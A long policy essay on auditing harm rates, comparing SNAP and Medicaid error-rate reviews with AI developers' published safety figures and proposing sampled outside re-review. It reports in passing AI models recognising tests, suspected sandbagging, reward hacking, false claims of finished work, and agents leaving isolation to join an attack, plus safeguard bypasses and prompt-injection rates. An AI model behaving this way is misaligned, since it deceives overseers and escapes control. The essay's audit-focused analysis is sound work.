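After the decision, Medicaid changed its rules so that, from 1993, states could choose to investigate particular problems, such as expensive groups of patients, without calculating an error rate. By 2017, 39 states had done so and 12 had kept the old system. As of 2020, the government hadn't recovered any money through Medicaid's older eligibility checks since 1992, according to GAO findings that KFF cites.

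In 1986, GAO asked whether one system should both help states find the causes of errors and decide how much money they lose for them. States need to find as many errors as possible to fix them, but the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to find few. Medicaid now partly separates the two tasks. Contractors measure each state's error rate every third year, and the state looks for problems in the years between.

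Congress had also asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the systems. The Academy's panel on food stamps recommended in 1987 that states stop doing the first review. Medicaid made that change for eligibility three decades later, but SNAP never has.

### Can a rate allow for difficult cases?

States have long complained that a single threshold ignores differences in their caseloads. A parent whose wages change every week is harder to assess than a pensioner with a fixed income, so a state with many working families might make more errors than others even if its staff are just as careful.

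In a study published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Puma and Hoaglin tested whether USDA could adjust states' error rates for differences in their caseloads. They used food stamp cases from fiscal 1984 to model the chance and size of an overpayment, the chance that a household was ineligible and the size of that error, and the household's benefit. The models included household size, income, savings, deductions and population density. They combined the models to estimate how much each state's caseload had raised or lowered its error rate.

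The adjustments ranged from a reduction of 2.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5 points, and in 15 states they were too large to attribute to chance. But when the researchers tried other reasonable sets of variables, several states' adjustments changed substantially, and some switched from helping a state to hurting it. Data from fiscal 1985 also suggested that the adjustments were unstable.

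Puma and Hoaglin concluded that the adjustments weren't stable enough for calculating penalties. That seems right, because a state could have gained or lost millions of dollars depending on which model USDA chose. Caseloads may still affect errors. Most of the models explained little of the variation in errors, so the data may have left out much of what makes a case difficult.

Even a reliable adjustment might allow for errors that a state could have prevented by spending more time on difficult cases. *Food Stamp Program Costs and Error Rates* (Logan, Rhodes and Sabia, 2006) relates errors to both the caseload and the work states put into assessing each household. Its models predict that error rates rise when the number of households grows and the budget for assessing them doesn't. Adjusting for a growing caseload would then partly compensate a state for failing to hire enough staff.

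### Outside review or two stages?

Having an outsider do the first review stops a state from reinvestigating only the cases in which its own reviewers found errors. The state still supplies the files, so it can influence the result by what it records. The outsider also knows less about local rules and systems, which CMS tries to address by having its contractor write a separate review plan for each state.

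States' disputes in Medicaid will tend to lower the error rate, as one-sided appeals do in SNAP, unless someone also rechecks a random sample of the payments that the contractor approved.

Two-stage review saves the verifier work if the first review's results correlate strongly with the verifier's. Suppose a state reviews 1,000 cases and a verifier rechecks 400 of them. The corrected rate is as precise as one from about 780 verifier reviews if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 470 if it is 0.5, according to the variance formula for the regression estimator.

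But the two reviews can also agree because the verifier relies on a file the state has reworked, as happened in SNAP. In the example, the verifier saves 380 reviews only if it can trust the evidence or collect its own.

A verifier could test this by also reviewing some cases that the state never sampled, which state reviewers would have had no reason to rework. If the state found errors in 5% of its cases and the verifier found them in 10% of 400 others, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Chance could plausibly explain figures of 8% and 10%, though, so the test could expose heavy manipulation but would often miss milder manipulation.

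## What harm rates do AI developers publish, and who can check them?

AI developers judge their own cases, as states do in SNAP, but no agency routinely re-reviews a sample of the developers' cases. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developers publish, which includes two kinds of rate that are easy to confuse.

A rate on test prompts is the share of replies that fail on a chosen set of prompts, often ones that earlier models handled badly. A rate in real use is the share of ordinary replies, conversations or users affected. Outsiders can repeat a test, but normally only the developer can measure a rate in real use.

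### Two kinds of rate for the same model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives Sol's failure rate on hard prompts and a forecast of its rate in real use. On hard prompts about sexual content, Sol failed 5.2% of the time. The forecast for real use was 0.07% of replies, about 75 times lower.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, failures on the hard sexual prompts fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, but the forecast rate in real use rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. For mental health, OpenAI also simulated long conversations with difficult users. The share of bad replies in those conversations fell from 18% to 0.9%, while the forecast rate in real use fell only from about 0.03% to 0.02%.

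The forecast changes are uncertain too. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't correct for testing many categories. Up to one in ten of the categories that hadn't changed could therefore appear to have changed.

OpenAI tested the simulation by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's real traffic. For banned content, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, and half of the categories had errors at least that large. An error of that size would put Sol's true harassment rate anywhere from about 7 to 10 per 100,000, instead of 8.6. For deception and similar misbehaviour, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

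Test rates may also become less informative as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low.

Published scores can also be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had configured the test incorrectly. An outsider could have found the mistake by rerunning HealthBench, which is public, but would have had no way to find a similar mistake in a rate measured from private conversations.

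### Comparing developers

Anthropic has published at least one harm rate from real use. In *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), it used a Claude model to screen about 1.5 million conversations and estimated that roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's harassment rate because the two use different standards, cases and judges.

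Test results are easier to compare if one outside organization gives every model the same tasks. On 1 December, Gray Swan, the red-teaming company that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, launched a public tracker with 17 tests. The company says it pays for these tests itself, controls what it publishes, and lets others reuse the results (Gray Swan, 2026).

One test measures *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

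Google did much better at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material a model reads. Attackers allowed up to 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate reported. So a single safety ranking of developers would be misleading.

The reward-hacking rates come from only 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 single runs would give 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs. Repeating a scenario gives a more precise rate for that scenario, but is little evidence of how the model would behave in a new one. Gray Swan's announcement gives the lowest rate as 0.7%, for a group of models that doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two accounts don't quite match. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for these problems to matter, but they could easily change the order of the top few models.

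Gray Swan has some ties to the companies it ranks. It does private testing for AI developers, and its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The company has published a conflict-of-interest policy, and others can check its open results for signs of bias.

The table compares some of these figures, along with a count of ChatGPT users in distress.

| Figure | Case and denominator | Judge | Published uncertainty | Outside check |
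|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use (forecast): harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.6 per 100,000 (OpenAI) | A new final reply to a past conversation | OpenAI's automated labels | Typical simulation error of 1.2 times | None described |
| Real use: ChatGPT users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% (OpenAI) | A user active in a given week | OpenAI's detection system | No interval, but a warning that estimates may change materially | Outside experts reviewed the definitions |
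| Test: sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.2% (OpenAI) | A reply to a hard prompt | OpenAI's grader | No interval | None described |
| Test: reward hacking by Grok 4.7, 50.9% (iAfrica) | An attempt at one of 25 scenarios | Gray Swan | None reported | An outsider ran the test |
| Test: hidden instructions followed by Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% (iAfrica) | Up to 15 attacks on the model | Gray Swan | None reported | An outsider ran the test |

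Many models have no published rate of either kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis found model-specific results for only 31, and only nine of those were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

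### ChatGPT users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of distress and how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced bad replies to those users. The table lists its figures for each kind, with automated test results converted into reductions in failures.

| Kind of distress | Weekly users showing signs | Fall in bad replies in real use | Fall on automated tests | Fall according to clinicians |
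|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so their combined share could be from 0.15% to 0.37%.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Its 0.15% figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Because the two figures use different standards as well as different units, dividing one by the other wouldn't show how many such messages each user sends.

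The clinicians' figures look worse partly because they compare the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with earlier versions of GPT-5. But the automated tests and the real-use estimates also differ from each other. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate in the automated tests fell from 73% to 8%, a much larger improvement than OpenAI estimated for real conversations.

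The clinicians' ratings are the closest thing here to a re-review. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies, about 500 to 700 for each kind of distress. But the replies came from difficult conversations rather than a random sample of the real traffic that OpenAI's software had judged, so the ratings can't be used to correct the 65% or the 0.15%.

OpenAI described its figures as its best current estimates and said later measurements might not be comparable. It doesn't seem to have published a new count of users in distress since. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) accompanied the original figures, and a later company post describes tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The October system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on another test, MentalHealthBench.

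The July forecast that Sol would break the mental health standard in 0.02% of replies is newer, but it counts bad replies rather than signs of distress. That rate is also twice the 0.01% of messages in which OpenAI had found possible signs of psychosis or mania. The July standard presumably covers a wider range of conversations, since otherwise bad replies would outnumber the messages showing those signs. False alarms could also explain some of the difference.

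### Can public chats stand in for private ones?

Sheahan and Carroll used public chats from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, to predict OpenAI's rates. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats without their names.

The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking judged the replies in 19 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and lying about tool use. The researchers then compared the resulting rates with OpenAI's estimates from real traffic, which used at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

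The predictions were off by about a factor of three on average, but the errors varied widely. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate, so a prediction of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate of 1 or 100 per 100,000. Forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic had errors a little over half as large.

WildChat ranked the five models within a category moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as real traffic, which is encouraging because the problem began with GPT-5.1 and so can't have appeared in the older conversations.

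The method failed for work that involves tools and many steps. In the six categories most relevant to such work, including false claims to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model sounds more confident than its reasoning justifies.

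The study shows that WildChat can roughly predict what GPT-5 Thinking would flag in private traffic, but not whether those flags are right. The same model judged both the WildChat replies and the private ones, so if it wrongly flagged harmless replies equally often in both, the two rates would agree but both would be too high. Re-review could reveal such errors. Outsiders can't confirm the factor of three, because OpenAI hasn't released the private conversations.

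Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that Anthropic's testing tool Petri had also scored, the two rankings were almost identical. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards unsafe behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common, less serious faults. They don't know which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

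The researchers recommend that developers collect new public conversations, with consent, and compare them with private traffic. This would help most with agents, but someone outside the company would still need to check the private side of the comparison.

### What social media companies let outsiders check

Social media companies have published harm rates measured in real use for years. Meta estimates *prevalence*, the share of Facebook views that were of content breaking a given rule. It samples views and has reviewers judge the content. Its first estimate for hate speech on Facebook, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 to 11 views in every 10,000.

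Meta counts each view as a case, so a post that a million people see counts far more than one that nobody sees. For very rare kinds of content, such as terrorism, Meta has given only an upper limit on the rate, because its samples contained too few violations for a precise estimate.

YouTube publishes a similar figure, the *violative view rate*, which estimates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules. YouTube calculates it by sampling videos and having reviewers judge them. It reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020.

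Outsiders have examined Meta's figures in two main ways. In 2019, academics convened by Yale Law School reviewed how Facebook defined and measured prevalence. They relied on Facebook's description of its method and did not audit the numbers. In 2022, the accounting firm EY went further and examined Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021. It concluded that Meta had calculated the figures fairly by its own stated criteria and that Meta's internal controls worked.

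EY's conclusion gives some protection against arithmetic mistakes and invented numbers. But neither review re-judged a random sample of posts or corrected the prevalence rate for Meta's mistakes. Like any process audit, EY's could have approved a rate based on a misread rule.

### From testing a model to reading the logs

The simplest access is what every customer has. GAO, Congress's auditor, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

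GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. One successful bypass shows that a safeguard can fail, which is what the investigators wanted to know, but not how often it fails.

Some organisations get earlier or deeper access under contract. For GPT-6.2, outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Another tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biological capabilities, while OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and underperformed, though the tests may also have measured different skills. The disagreement shows why a second tester is useful, but these testers measured capabilities rather than harm in ordinary use.

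Contracts can limit what outsiders learn. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that the terms are rarely public and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. This creates a risk of selective publication even if the testers are honest.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got closer to what a verifier would need. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR reviewed the agents' behaviour and reasoning and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

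METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. An outsider could hardly have reached that conclusion by only testing the model. So a developer can let an independent group study detailed records of what its agents did.

But METR examined these records because something had already gone wrong, so its findings can't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. Estimating a harm rate would require similar access to runs chosen at random, including thousands in which nothing seemed to go wrong. The records also came from a test, which raises fewer privacy problems than customers' work would.

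OpenAI may already be doing part of the first review that such a sample would require. The Astra system card says the company now automatically monitors all external use of the model that involves tools for misaligned behaviour. If OpenAI kept the verdicts, a verifier could sample both flagged and unflagged runs.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. How much this helps check harm rates depends on the terms. An evaluator who attends safety meetings but can't choose which conversations to read could review the process, as EY did at Meta, but couldn't re-review the cases.

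### The proposal for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in January 2026. Independent auditors would get confidential access to a company's models, records and staff, verify its safety claims, and publish their conclusions. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it uses its models internally and protects them from theft. The auditors could choose their own measures as well as check the company's.

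The proposal has four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit provides:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more access to confidential information and requires less trust in the company's statements. It also looks at risks across the company. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the leading developers.
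- Level 3 would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out any deception large enough to affect their conclusions. It isn't feasible yet either.

The levels are a useful guide to what a recheck of individual outputs could prove, although the executive summary doesn't prescribe one. At level 1, a company might choose the conversations or supply only its grader's notes, and the verifier would have the same problem as the federal reviewers who relied on states' files. A random draw from the company's log seems to fit level 2. Proving that the company hadn't removed harmful conversations from the log beforehand would come closer to level 4.

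Verifiers can start re-reviewing at level 2, without waiting for level 4. They could find honest mistakes and vague standards, which may well be more common than deliberate deception, but they would have to state that they assume the log is complete.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditors and developers, so that auditors stay independent. They also want a separate body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the US. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from it. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, though such people also know the most about what current access allows.

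An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks when a company changes its model. The proposal would therefore have findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. To apply this to a harm rate, the verifier would have to state which model version, dates and grader it checked.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require developers to describe their safety work and report serious incidents. The table separates three duties that are easy to confuse.

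| Law or agreement | Must publish a harm rate? | Must have an outside audit? | Must let outsiders recheck individual cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | No | No general audit, but the EU can evaluate models itself | No fixed recheck |
| EU Digital Services Act, for very large online platforms | Error rates for automated moderation | Yes, every year | No fixed recheck |
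| White House accord of September 2026 | Not among its reported terms | Yes, but voluntary | Not among its reported terms |

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model. They must state in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer whose chatbot harassed one user in a thousand could comply without reporting the harassment. New York's law takes a similar approach.

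The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which also calls for independent evaluations in many cases. These evaluations assess the model's risks and don't have to include a sample of its past conversations.

The EU's law on online platforms comes closest to the system described here. Very large platforms must publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate, and an independent auditor must check each year that they comply. Auditors may test a sample of decisions, but the law doesn't require them to publish a corrected error rate like USDA's.

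Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed in the White House accord to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies will largely police themselves. The accord has no legal force, so a company would face no penalty under it for refusing to show its auditor the logs.

Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to requiring figures about real use. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. But this count isn't a harm rate, because it could double if the chatbot became better at noticing distress, if more people used it, or if a larger share of its users were in danger. To tell which had happened, the state would need the number of users and a check of conversations in which the chatbot made no referral.

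## How would sampled re-review of an AI developer's rate work?

A re-review of an AI developer's harm rate could combine existing methods. The random subsample and regression correction would come from SNAP, the locked list and public dice roll from election audits, and the heavier sampling of risky content from Pinterest's system. This combination is a proposal, and the developer and figures in the worked example are hypothetical.

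Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* that developers should report how often each category of harmful output occurs and how they define and detect it. They say a company would need to analyse only a small sample and could automate much of the analysis, but they don't propose that an outsider rejudge the sample. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to verify developers' claims, and a re-review could be one test within the much broader audits they describe.

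### Checking one month's rate

Suppose a developer wants to publish how often its chatbot falsely claims to have done something, such as running a test or opening a web page. Before March begins, it publishes a population statement that gives the written standard, the model version, the dates and the types of conversation that the rate will leave out. Each case is one conversation, which counts as harmful if at least one reply makes such a false claim.

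The chatbot has 10 million conversations in March, and the sampling frame contains 9 million of them. The other million are temporary chats, which the developer doesn't keep, and business customers' conversations, which it has promised not to read.

A classifier labels each conversation in the frame and flags 180,000, or 2%. The developer adds each label and a hash of the conversation's text to its list before archiving the conversation, because archived logs can be hard to search. OpenAI (2025) told a court that it compresses ChatGPT conversations for long-term storage, leaving only limited details, such as the date, searchable. If the labels are already recorded, the developer has to decompress only the conversations drawn for the sample.

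In early April the developer publishes a hash of the whole list. The developer, the verifier and outside groups then roll dice in public to produce a seed, which selects 5,000 flagged and 15,000 unflagged conversations for the first review.

The developer's grader marks 1,500 of the flagged conversations (30%) and 30 of the unflagged ones (0.2%) as harmful. Weighting each group by its share of all conversations gives a reported rate of 2% × 30% + 98% × 0.2%, or about 0.80%. A reader who allowed only for sampling error would put the true rate between about 0.72% and 0.87%.

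The developer seals these verdicts by publishing a hash of them. A second dice roll then selects the verifier's subsample of 500 flagged and 3,500 unflagged conversations. Because the selection comes after the sealing, the developer can't take special care over the verdicts that the verifier will check.

The verifier's reviewers read the conversations in mixed order, along with records of the tools the model used. They don't see the flags or the first verdicts. They can't read seven of the unflagged conversations because users have deleted them. The organisers also plant 100 conversations that contain known false claims, and the reviewers catch 95.

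The reviewers and the developer's grader disagree about 60 conversations. Third readers, who don't know which side gave which verdict, decide all 60, agreeing with the reviewers on 39 and with the grader on 21. They also read 300 conversations on which the two sides agreed, and change none of the verdicts. This is only weak evidence that the agreed verdicts are right, because up to about 1% of them could still be wrong, and the harm rate itself is only about 1%. The planted conversations are better evidence that the reviewers miss few false claims.

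The verifier publishes the final counts:

| Stratum | Both judged harmful | Developer only | Verifier only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (500 read) | 140 | 5 | 25 | 330 |
| Unflagged (3,493 read) | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3,478 |

In the flagged stratum, the verifier's rate is 33%. The developer had marked 29% of this subsample as harmful, compared with 30% of its full sample, so the regression estimator raises the rate to 33.9%. In the unflagged stratum, the verifier's rate is 0.4%, twice the developer's. This rate needs no adjustment, because the developer's rate was the same in the subsample as in the full sample.

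The corrected rate is therefore 2% × 33.9% + 98% × 0.4%, or 1.07%. Its standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.9% to 1.3%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because much of the correction comes from the eight unflagged conversations that only the verifier judged harmful. Each one represents about 2,500 conversations in the log.

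Counting the seven deleted conversations as harmful would raise the rate to 1.27%. The verifier publishes both figures and the share of conversations left out of the sampling frame, which is 10%. If the omitted conversations contained no false claims, the rate for all 10 million conversations would be 0.96%. If false claims were three times as common in them as in the frame, the rate would be about 1.28%.

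### Hours and cost

The cost depends mainly on how long a conversation takes to read. The figures in the table are for short conversations and reviewers who need training but no professional qualification.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Re-review | 4,100 conversations, including the planted ones, at 6 minutes each | 410 |
| Third readers | 360 conversations at 10 minutes each | 60 |
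| Training | 8 reviewers for 10 hours each | 80 |
| Total | | 550 |

At $80 an hour, including overheads, this work would cost $44,000. Another $100,000 for a statistician, a secure room, software and publishing the results would bring the total to $144,000, or about $36 per conversation. SNAP's state reviews cost roughly $1,700 to $2,200 each, mostly because a reviewer has to investigate a household's finances.

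Reviewing harder cases would cost more. If clinicians charged $200 an hour and took 20 minutes per conversation and 30 minutes per dispute, the total would be about $425,000. Neither estimate includes the developer's first review.

Checking 20 categories of harm every month at $144,000 per check would cost about $35 million a year. The largest developers may be able to afford that, but it is hard to justify for every category. The verifier could instead wait until the developer has published and sealed all 20 rates, then choose two at random to check each quarter. That would cost about $1.2 million a year, and the developer would still have to prepare every rate as if the verifier might check it.

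### What carries over from benefit programmes

The random subsample carries over directly, because it works for any cases that someone can list. The rate correction also carries over. From it, readers learn that the log probably contains about 96,000 harmful conversations instead of 72,000, whereas a pass-or-fail audit might show only that the developer's grader was unreliable.

Under the SNAP rules in the eCFR, a state has 60 days after receiving the findings of a federal review to plan fixes for the problems, and USDA later assesses whether the fixes work. An AI developer could have the same deadline to plan improvements to its grader.

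A separate sample of refusals, like SNAP's sample of denials, wouldn't need to be large. USDA aims to recheck 160 denials and similar decisions a year in a large state. A random sample of 160 refusals would show the share that were wrong to within about 8 percentage points, enough to reveal a model that often refuses legitimate requests.

SNAP's surcharge for incomplete cases needs to be stricter. In the example, it would add less than 0.001 percentage points for the seven deleted conversations, so a developer could delete a few damaging ones with almost no effect on its rate. Counting all seven as harmful would add 0.2 points, which is enough to deter deletion, but the developer should have a chance to show who deleted each conversation and when.

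Congress and USDA write the SNAP rules, so a state can't lower its error rate by redefining an error, but an AI developer writes its own standard and can loosen it. If it does, the verifier should judge some cases under both the old and new versions to show how much of any change in the rate comes from the new wording.

Benefit payments also leave records outside the agency, such as at a bank, but a developer may hold the only record of what its model wrote. A payment error has a dollar value, while a model's false claim that it ran a test may be harmless or may lead someone to install broken software.

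SNAP reviewers can also question the household. Chatbot users, however, have no duty to answer a verifier's questions, and contacting them would reveal that a stranger had read their conversation. The verifier can therefore determine whether the model made a false claim, but usually not whether the user relied on it.

### Keeping conversations private

A copyright lawsuit has tested some ways of sharing chatbot logs. The New York Times and other news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations and later agreed to a sample of 20 million, but the two sides then fought over whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample.

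OpenAI argued that removing names and contact details still leaves private information, such as someone's finances or immigration status. It also cited a 2006 case in which AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches.

OpenAI offered instead to find the relevant conversations with search terms and text matching, and to describe the rest with classifiers. A district judge upheld the order to turn over the full sample in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI's method might have worked for copied articles, because software can search for matching text. It would not work for a re-review, which has to find the harmful conversations that the developer's classifier missed.

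A developer can also redact too much. Ten days after that ruling, a magistrate judge called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). The news organisations say there were about 19 billion automatic redactions, according to *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. That would be about 950 per conversation.

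In July the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Their filing, The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), alleges that the company skewed the sample by replacing millions of the conversations they had requested. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

A re-review could avoid some disputes by setting its rules before the sample is drawn. The developer could not replace sampled cases with others, and the verifier would first test the redaction software on other conversations. A reviewer who couldn't judge a case because of a redaction could ask a privacy officer to uncover that passage.

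A re-review would also expose far fewer conversations. The news organisations and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, so even 20 million would contain only about 200 to 1,200 relevant ones. In the example, people read about 4,000 conversations to measure a much more common problem.

The reviewers could work in a secure room at the developer's office, on computers without internet access, and take out only their verdicts. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar on-site access for a few auditors under a strict confidentiality agreement, and note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and security testers. A secure room would keep reviewers from copying users' conversations, though the reviewers would still be strangers reading them.

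Two users have filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI lets outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A developer should at least tell users beforehand that an independent reviewer might read a random sample of conversations.

Asking for permission would respect users more, and CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommends letting people donate their chatbot data to researchers. But volunteers may use a chatbot differently from other people. If the classifier flags 2% of all conversations but only 1.2% of volunteers' conversations, the volunteers aren't representative. Similar flag rates would be weak evidence that they are, since the two groups could still differ in the harm that the classifier misses.

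With protected hardware, people might not have to read most of the conversations. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it ran. The developer would supply encrypted conversations, a judge model chosen by the verifier would assess them, and only the totals would come out. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests, cites a 2025 proposal by Schnabl and colleagues to run AI safety benchmarks this way. Private conversations would be harder to handle, because the hardware can't prove that the developer supplied all of them or that the judge model's verdicts are right, so people would still have to read some.

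### Disputed standards, new models and different users

A developer could pass a re-review by choosing a lenient standard. Suppose 12 of the 21 disputes that the developer won in the example were about the model saying things like "I've double-checked this" when it had checked nothing. The third readers decided that the written standard didn't cover such statements, but critics might reasonably think it should.

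The verifier can show how much the wording matters by publishing a second rate that counts those 12 conversations as harmful. If 7 of them were flagged and 5 unflagged, the rate would rise from 1.07% to about 1.24%. The true rate under the stricter standard could be even higher, because the developer and the verifier may both have judged other conversations with similar phrases harmless.

The developer may also be about to replace the model by the time the verifier publishes its rate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 only about three months apart, and a verifier might not publish the March rate until June. The old rate would still record what users experienced and help show how accurate the developer's published rates tend to be, but the developer shouldn't use it to advertise the new model.

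A model update in the middle of March would cause a different problem, because a rate of 1.07% could be the average of 0.6% before the update and about 1.5% after it. The list should therefore include each conversation's model version, so that the verifier can treat each version as its own stratum. With the sample split equally between two versions, the standard error for each would be about 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.09. A change in the written standard also needs a date, and reviewers should normally apply the standard in force when the conversation took place.

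Comparing developers is difficult even when they use the same standard. Suppose two models each make false claims in 0.5% of ordinary chats and 3% of coding tasks. If coding is 10% of one developer's traffic and 50% of the other's, their overall rates will be 0.75% and 1.75%, although the models are equally reliable at each kind of work.

Statisticians can adjust for this by applying each developer's rates to the same mix of work. If coding made up 30% of that mix, both developers would have a rate of 1.25%. But the adjustment covers only measured differences, and similar adjustments for food stamp caseloads proved unstable. To rank models, it is probably better to give them all the same prompts, as Sheahan and Carroll did with public chats. Re-review is better for checking a developer's claim about its own traffic.

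### Events too rare to sample

Random sampling works for false claims because they are fairly common. OpenAI measured harassment for GPT-5.4 at 63.4 per 100,000 replies. If harmful conversations were that rare and the classifier caught half of them, the 3,500 unflagged conversations would contain only about one, and the interval would be too wide to confirm or reject the published rate.

The sample is almost useless for finding a single catastrophic conversation. Suppose one of the 9 million conversations helps someone plan a mass killing. The verifier would have a 1 in 360 chance of drawing it if the classifier flagged it, and a 1 in 2,520 chance if the classifier missed it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, a verifier would have to read 95% of the log.

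The rate also counts every harmful conversation equally. SNAP avoids this by counting dollars, and a developer could give each case a severity score. But one extremely severe case could then dominate the estimate.

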